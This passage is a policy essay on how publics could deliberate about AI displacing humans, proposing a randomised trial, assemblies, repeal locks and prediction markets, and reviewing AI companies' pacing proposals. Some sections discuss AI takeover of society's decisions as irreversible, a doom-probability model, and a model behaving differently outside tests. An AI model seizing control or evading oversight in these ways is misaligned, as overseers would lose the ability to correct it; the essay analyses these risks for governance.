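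The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is more reassuring. They contacted the same people again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A delay of several months therefore removes most of the effect of a single conversation. It wouldn't remove the effect of an assistant that people talk to every day, because each conversation could renew it. A follow-up survey should ask people how often they discuss the subject with an AI, and which AI they use.

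In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) worry about a different use of the same technology. They think AI summaries of public opinion can help a society understand itself, as long as people treat them as a compass and not as a decision. They mention Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one voter and then works out who should run the country. The Habermas Machine is very different, since people read its statements and can reject them. But a government could skip that step and act on a model's predictions of what its citizens would say. If it used those predictions to decide whether AI should run the courts, it would already have handed AI a decision it was supposed to put to its citizens.

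### A trial that could answer the question

Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to different kinds of deliberation about displacement and then asked them again when a date they had planned for arrived. The trial below would do that, comparing three groups recruited from a random sample of the public. Everyone would agree to take part before learning their group, so that people who love debating couldn't all end up in the same one.

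The first group would get only information, reading a briefing at home and watching recordings of experts who disagree with each other. The second would get the same briefing and experts, and would also discuss the questions in groups of ten with a human moderator. The third would use Future Design. They would spend the same number of hours in groups of the same size, but would speak for part of the time as people living in 2060 before deciding as themselves. Comparing either discussion group with the first group would show what discussion adds to information.

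Each question would offer a choice between a smaller, earlier gain from letting AI take over institutions and a larger, later gain from keeping humans in control. The voter who wanted to protect human control of institutions starting in 2040 faced a similar choice. Half of the participants should also get some extra questions in which human control brings the smaller, earlier gain and AI control brings the larger, later one, to separate impatience from a dislike of AI.

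| | Near date | Far date |
|---|---|---|
| Work | From next year, the town replaces its office staff with AI and saves money at once, or keeps them and gains more the year after | The same choice for most jobs in the country, from 2060 |
| Control | From next year, AI decides benefit claims and clears the backlog, or officials decide them and the system improves more the year after | The same choice for the courts, from 2060 |
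| Existence | No near version | Over several centuries, AI successors gradually take humanity's place and nobody dies early |

Participants would answer before the event, straight after it, and a year later. By then, the early gain promised "from next year" would be immediate, and switching to it since the end of the event would count as a reversal. The far questions would serve as a check, because 2060 would still be decades away and any switching on those questions would be ordinary instability or a response to the news. If people gave up protection much more often on the near questions, the closeness of the gain would be a likely reason.

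The extinction question can't produce a reversal of this kind, but it can still show whether an opinion lasts. It would also be the first decent measurement of whether the public thinks replacement is acceptable at all. Half the participants should see the word "replace" and half "succeed".

Real stakes would also help. The organisers could promise that everyone will do a short task for a bonus at the final survey and can choose who marks it. If they chose an AI, they would get £20 that day. If they chose a human panel, they would get £24 a month later. People would choose once in advance and again on the day. This is a small version of the choice about courts, but participants would actually get what they picked.

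### How many people it needs

Suppose that 40% of people who only read the briefing reverse their preference, and that deliberation cuts this to 25%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. By the standard formula, a study would need 152 people in each group to meet those standards.

That number assumes that everyone answers independently, but people who have spent a weekend together don't. One brilliant speaker may lead all ten members of a discussion group to lean the same way. The intraclass correlation measures this effect as the share of the variation in answers that lies between discussion groups instead of within them. With a correlation of 0.05 and groups of ten, the sample has to be 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, or 221 people in each arm of the trial. Some people will also drop out before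 the final survey. If 30% do, the trial has to start with 316 people in each arm, or 948 in total.

| Step | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Independent answers | 152 |
| Allowing for discussion in groups of ten | 221 |
| Allowing for 30% dropout | 316 |

The 30% dropout rate is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 31% in their follow-up on political attitudes, where 2,782 of about 4,055 people responded. The total number of participants is also realistic, since Stanford's 2023 chatbot forum had 1,545. The group that only reads the briefing could be smaller because its members don't influence each other, but keeping it at 316 leaves a margin in case more of them lose interest.

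The 40% is closer to a guess. It roughly matches the share of Halevy's students whose choice moved by more than a dollar in four weeks, but some of those students became more patient, and nobody has measured reversals on displacement. At least some apparent reversals would also come from random switching. In Jenke and King's surveys, 23% of people changed sides within minutes. If half of them went each way, 11% or 12% of people would appear to reverse even without present bias. A small pilot would give better estimates of both the reversal rate and the rate of random switching.

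The sample would also be too small to detect some interesting effects. If deliberation cut reversals only half as much, from 40% to 32.5%, each group would need about 1,335 people. Testing whether Future Design works better than ordinary deliberation could take even more, because the difference might be only a few percentage points. The trial also makes two main comparisons, one for each kind of discussion, which raises the risk of a false positive. Splitting the 5% risk between them would increase the originally planned sample to about 385 people per group. If there is money for only one improvement, this increase is probably the best choice.

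### Reading the results

A fall in reversals could be misleading. If deliberation persuaded almost everyone to take the early gain from the start, hardly anyone could reverse, and the method would seem very good at making people consistent. The researchers should therefore also report how many people chose protection both times and how many chose the early gain both times. They shouldn't count only those who chose protection at first, because deliberation may change who those people are.

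During the year, AI will improve, there may be a scandal or a medical breakthrough, and some people will change their minds for good reasons. Random assignment helps, since all three groups will live through the same news, but people who have deliberated may pay more attention to it or draw different lessons. The final survey should ask everyone what, if anything, has changed their mind. A fresh random sample should answer the same questions the same week, to show how far opinion has moved among people who never took part.

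The researchers should show participants who reverse their preferences the reasons they wrote a year earlier and ask whether they still find them convincing. Someone who says "yes, but I want the money now" shows present bias. Someone who says "no, because the AI turned out to be fairer than the officials" has learned something, and the trial should count them separately. Half of the participants could also reread the briefing before they answer, which would show how much of any change was due to forgetting.

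If Future Design makes many more people choose protection but they reverse their choices as often as everyone else, that would fit the laboratory game, where representatives of the future made groups more generous but not more consistent. If people who only read the briefing do as well as those who talked, governments could save a lot of money by mailing out briefings instead of holding discussions. If nothing reduces reversals, that would suggest that a public that wants to keep its plans needs some kind of commitment more than further discussion.

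The team running the trial should have no stake in the outcome. That rules out AI companies, campaigners against AI, and the people who invented the methods, though all of them should check that the briefing is fair. The team should publish its definition of a reversal before collecting data, because several definitions are reasonable and choosing the one that gave the most favorable result would be tempting.

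One year is still short compared with the voter's fourteen-year wait. The cheapest way to extend the trial would be to add a question about a choice that takes effect in 2032, keep everyone's contact details, and ask them again that year.

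## Whether deliberated views could guide policy on displacement

Governments will make many decisions about AI before anyone could get results from such a trial. Some of these decisions depend mostly on what people value and how much risk they will accept, and a considered public view could help with them now. Others depend on facts that a group of volunteers can't establish in a few weekends.

### Which questions a public can settle

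In an August essay, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four jobs that people often lump together as governing AI. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, since this takes reflection and is rarely urgent. They are badly suited to working out why an AI system has gone wrong, which needs specialists and a quick answer, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They are also too slow to respond to an emergency, but they can decide beforehand what officials may do. Afterwards, they can judge whether the officials acted legitimately.

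To test this division, suppose a government wants an AI system to decide appeals from people who have lost a disability benefit, with no official, judge or minister able to overturn its decisions.

| Question | Kind of question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should people have a right to a human decision, even if humans make more mistakes? | Values | An assembly |
| How many wrong refusals are acceptable in exchange for quicker decisions? | Acceptable risk | An assembly |
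| How often is the AI wrong, and does it behave the same way outside tests? | Diagnosis | Specialists |
| The AI has begun refusing almost everyone. Should officials switch it off today? | Emergency | Officials, within limits an assembly set earlier |
| Did the officials keep to those limits? | Review | A later assembly |

Suppose that 100,000 people with valid claims appeal each year, and that officials wrongly refuse 6% of them and the AI 3%. The AI would wrongly refuse 3,000 fewer people a year. Suppose also that specialists estimate a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes the AI refuse everyone. Averaged over many years, such faults would add about 1,000 wrong refusals a year, so the AI would still make about 2,000 fewer than officials. But people could reasonably think that one disastrous year in a hundred is worse than 3,000 extra mistakes in every other year. Specialists can estimate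 the 3% and the 1%, but no one can determine from those figures which is worse.

An assembly could give a conditional answer, such as allowing the AI to decide appeals as long as it makes at most half as many mistakes as officials. Such a view stays useful when the facts change. If the AI later got worse and the public withdrew its support, the public would be applying the same view to new information. The French climate convention, which Xiyue offers as a good example of applying values to a goal, also shows the danger of mixing the jobs, because its members wrote detailed measures without knowing whether these would meet the target.

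Values and diagnosis are harder to separate than the table suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. A specialist who counts only departures from the rules will score a cruel but lawful refusal as correct. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on human extinction, argues that abstract definitions often hide moral assumptions, sometimes without the researcher noticing. The assembly should therefore agree on what counts as a mistake before the specialists start counting.

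Xiyue's division also conflicts with the government's plan, because the AI doesn't have final authority if officials can switch it off in an emergency and a later assembly can have the AI's decisions undone. A government that accepts the division in full has therefore rejected the plan, and only has to decide how much the AI may decide before a human steps in.

AI executives were arguing about a larger version of this question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems where this is safe. Supporters of this view draw an analogy with self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their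 free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish.

Deciding a benefit appeal is a task with a beginning and an end, but it is also the state using its power over someone. The comparison with cars doesn't help much, because people agree on what a crash is but disagree about what a fair decision is. Executives know far more than the public about what their systems can do, but that doesn't make them experts on fairness.

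### Binding later publics

Suppose an assembly in 2026 decides that a human must always be able to overturn the AI's decisions. If later publics can easily drop the rule, they may do so as soon as it becomes inconvenient, but if it is hard to drop, they may be stuck with a mistake made by people who knew much less about AI. Ireland's abortion ban was hard to drop in this way, because parliament could not lift it without a referendum.

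Taking steps that people can reverse is the simplest protection against error. The government could let the AI decide 90% of appeals and send a random 10% to officials, which would keep trained staff in place and show every year whether the AI or the officials make more mistakes. On the figures above, officials would wrongly refuse 300 more of those 10,000 appeals a year than the AI would. An assembly could consider whether being able to go back justifies those extra errors. Small steps can still add up, as they did for the self-torturer, so the assembly should also say how far the steps may go in total.

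A supermajority lock makes a rule harder to repeal by requiring more than a simple majority. It can be combined with repeated assemblies, each with new members, to show whether a view depends on who took part. Suppose a new assembly of 100 randomly chosen people votes on repeal every four years. The table shows the chance that at least one of ten assemblies repeals the rule, if the public's considered view stays the same and each member votes independently.

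| Share of the public that would favour repeal after deliberating | Simple majority | Simple majority in two assemblies running | 60% of votes | Two-thirds of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 76% | 14% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 55% | Almost certain | Almost certain | 87% | 9% |

If a simple majority were enough for repeal, a rule that most people want would probably be repealed because of who happened to be selected for an assembly. Requiring a two-thirds majority would probably keep a rule in place for 40 years after most people had come to reject it. Requiring two assemblies in a row to vote for repeal looks like the best compromise. If 55% of people favour repeal, it would take about three assemblies on average, compared with five or six if a 60% majority were required. Real members influence each other, so actual results would vary more and the risk of an unwanted repeal would be higher.

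Whether these locks hold depends on how many people want a change, not on why they want it. If 70% of the public in 2040 wants the early gain from AI because it has become imminent, none of the locks will hold for long.

Delaying every repeal before it takes effect would address the temptation more directly. The voter in the earlier example turns against her law in 2040 only because the growth has become immediate. Suppose a repeal passed in 2040 could take effect only in 2042, with the same gains available then. The growth and the protection would both lie in the future, so she would value the growth at 70 and the protection at 84, and she would keep the law. The pair with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5 would need a delay of at least two periods, since they already switch one period before the date. A public whose values had really changed would still get its repeal, two years later. An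 impatient public might try to abolish the delay, so abolishing it should also be subject to a delay.

Dated reviews, like plans that depend on counting the years, set the time of the decision in law. The most important choice is which policy lapses if nobody acts. If human oversight of appeals ends in 2040 unless parliament renews it, an impatient public can end it by doing nothing. If the AI's authority ends in 2040 instead, its supporters have to make their case again, with fourteen years of records as evidence.

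Locks, such as supermajority requirements, make the most sense when one choice is much harder to undo than the other. A country could require 60% to remove the last human officials from appeals but a simple majority to bring them back. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect any AI takeover of society's main decisions to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would grow so much faster than ours. If they are right, no later majority could restore human control, so all the safeguards have to be in place before a takeover.

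The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a non-binding system that combines surveys with betting. Each year, a survey would ask people whether decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years earlier were mistakes, and whether the government did too much or too little. People could bet now on the results of those future surveys. For example, a contract might pay $1 if most people surveyed in 2046 call a decision made today a mistake. If it trades at 70 cents, traders think there is roughly a 70% chance of that, and opponents of the decision could cite the price. Christiano thinks a philanthropist could set this up for a few million dollars, starting with bets on the following year's survey and gradually extending them to later ones.

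The proposal would cost little and could discourage politicians from doing things that everyone expects to regret, but it has some practical problems over long periods. At 5% interest, even a contract certain to pay a dollar in twenty years would trade at about 38 cents today, unless the organisers invested the stakes. Markets are also a poor guide to extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that everyone will die. Growiec and Prettner repeat a similar warning about forecasting websites, where people can safely predict survival because nobody would be left to mark them wrong.

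With displacement, the bigger problem is that a market could predict people's views accurately and still mislead. If AI assistants would persuade people to love AI courts by 2046, traders should bet on that outcome, and the high price would look like a reason to adopt the courts. It would help to bet on what an assembly would say in 2046 after hearing critics and learning how people came to hold their views. There should also be a second market on what people would say if the government kept human judges, because they might be content either way.

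Other proposals give more power to people who will be around longer. In *Age-Weighted Voting*, MacAskill (2019) explored giving younger people's votes more weight, but wanted much more investigation before endorsing the idea. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John prefers youth citizens' assemblies that people in the future would hold to account. A member aged 20 in 2026 could still be alive in 2080 to answer for a decision about AI courts. Such accountability wouldn't help with a plan that has to last for centuries.

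### Who decides if the public doesn't

Without a public view, whoever is building or studying the technology decides which risks to take. Cremer and Kemp argue that giving a tiny minority special influence over humanity's fate is very risky. They say the most influential approach to studying existential risk combines three beliefs: that beings more advanced than humans could have better lives, that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broad family of theories that includes the second belief.

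These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition concerned "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential, rather than humans as such. By that definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, but it might not be one if flourishing AI successors replaced us. Many people would find both conclusions strange. Anyone who asks an expert for the chance of an existential catastrophe should therefore check which definition the expert is using.

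Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view can still be correct. But they argue that when nobody knows which moral theory is right, relying on one that few people share is a gamble with other people's lives. They also think we can't follow the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion to make humanity safe first and then reflect at length on what it should become, because being safe includes avoiding dystopias, and we can't identify a dystopia without deciding what is valuable. Extinction is the exception, since they think most people would agree to avoid it, but we would still need to know how large a risk of extinction people would accept in return for other benefits.

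Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for all of humanity may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. This result changes only if there is no limit to how much extra wealth can improve life. The risk worth accepting depends on how much better life could get. In a simplified example where life as it is now scores 100 and extinction scores 0, someone who scores the best possible AI future at 110 should accept a risk of up to about 9% to get it, and someone who scores it at 150 should accept up to 33%. If both put the risk at 20%, they will disagree about whether to go ahead even though they agree on the facts.

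A handful of people who score the future at 150 could therefore take a gamble that most people would refuse. Growiec and Prettner note that leaders of AI companies have put the chance of doom at about 10% to 25% while continuing to build. This doesn't prove that they are unusually tolerant of risk, since they may think rivals would go ahead anyway and stopping would achieve nothing. Amodei also rejects the comparison with rolling dice, arguing that careful developers can make the risk much smaller. But finding out whether the public would accept the same gamble requires asking people.

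The public may also have some control over the risk itself. In Growiec and Prettner's account, doom requires that sufficiently powerful AI arrives (p₁) and takes over the main decisions (p₂). Its goals must also either be wrong from the start (p₃) or go wrong later in a way nobody can correct (p₄). The total risk is p₁p₂(p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄), which is 19% if each probability is one half. Most of these probabilities are for specialists to estimate, but p₂ is partly a choice, because AI could take over through people voluntarily handing it decisions. If public refusal to do so halved p₂, the total risk would fall to 9%. Refusal would achieve less if competition forced people to hand over decisions or the AI seized control.

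### Speed, secrecy and competition

The French convention lasted nine months. If its members had studied the latest AI, what they learned would have been out of date by the end. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No assembly could rule on each new model at that speed. An assembly could set conditions in advance, as long as they were based on what a model can do and not on which model it is.

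AI could speed up deliberation by summarising contributions from tens of thousands of people. But Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that using AI to process 50,000 responses in two days would skip the slow reflection that makes deliberation worthwhile. AI summaries can also leave out minority views, and most public bodies don't have the staff to check the summaries.

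Secrecy is a harder problem, because an assembly that knows only about public models is judging older technology. Castro mentions reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have asked whether some of their internal models could ever be released safely. Independent evaluators who work inside the companies could brief members on what the newest systems can do, leaving out anything that would help someone build a weapon. Members wouldn't need those details to decide, for example, whether a company may keep one of these systems without telling the government.

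A single country may not be able to carry out what its public wants. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. An American assembly couldn't produce one, though it could show negotiators what sacrifices the public would accept. Competition is a much weaker objection to keeping humans in charge of benefit appeals. A company that keeps slow human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, but a benefits office doesn't compete for claimants.

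There is also little evidence that deliberated views last, and most of them didn't last after the best-documented poll. This is a good reason not to treat the result of one weekend's deliberation as a permanent mandate. But undeliberated opinion changes too, as do governments and executives, so for most decisions it is sensible to keep consulting the public.

Asking people again is no use once a decision is irreversible. New enthusiasm for giving AI permanent control may be temporary, so it shouldn't be enough to act on, since people couldn't go back if it faded. New reluctance may be temporary too, but following it is safer because people can change their minds later. Waiting still does harm, however. In the example of benefit appeals, each year of it would mean about 2,000 more wrong refusals.

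### Openings in late 2026

Ireland may be the first country to put much of this to a national assembly. In June 2026, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended holding one on how the country should deal with the changes AI will bring. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, who cited an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs. Such an assembly would certainly discuss displacement from work. But a question about how to deal with the changes could easily leave out whether to allow some of them, so the members should have a say in its wording.

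A report from a one-day event in Edinburgh calls for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The 99 participants came mainly from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups, so they weren't a random sample of the public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* also cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. A permanent body could ask new members the same question every few years, which a one-off assembly can't do.

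The AI companies' own proposals contain less about the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Amodei wants democratic governments to set that pace together with the industry, so ordinary people would have a say mainly through the politicians they elect, and none of the five parts includes a way to ask them directly.

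Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further proposals from Amodei that would give people a little more influence. Amodei thinks American states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In American courts, a jury often decides whether a company was careless. This is a form of public review by randomly chosen citizens, but it happens only after the harm, so it would be useless against extinction.

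For now, the steps are voluntary. Anthropic is delaying its next model and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Companies can easily reverse steps like these, which helps if the steps turn out to be mistaken but also makes them easy to abandon if they become expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all.

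OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, leaves more room for the public. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But OpenAI doesn't say how society would decide, where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

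An assembly could help fill the first of these gaps. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It would be pointless to ask a random group of citizens which score is too low, but they could say that nobody should build a model whose actions people can't monitor, or that no model should run a public office unless officials could take over again within a month. Specialists would then have to work out which models met those conditions, and a later assembly could check whether the companies had respected them.
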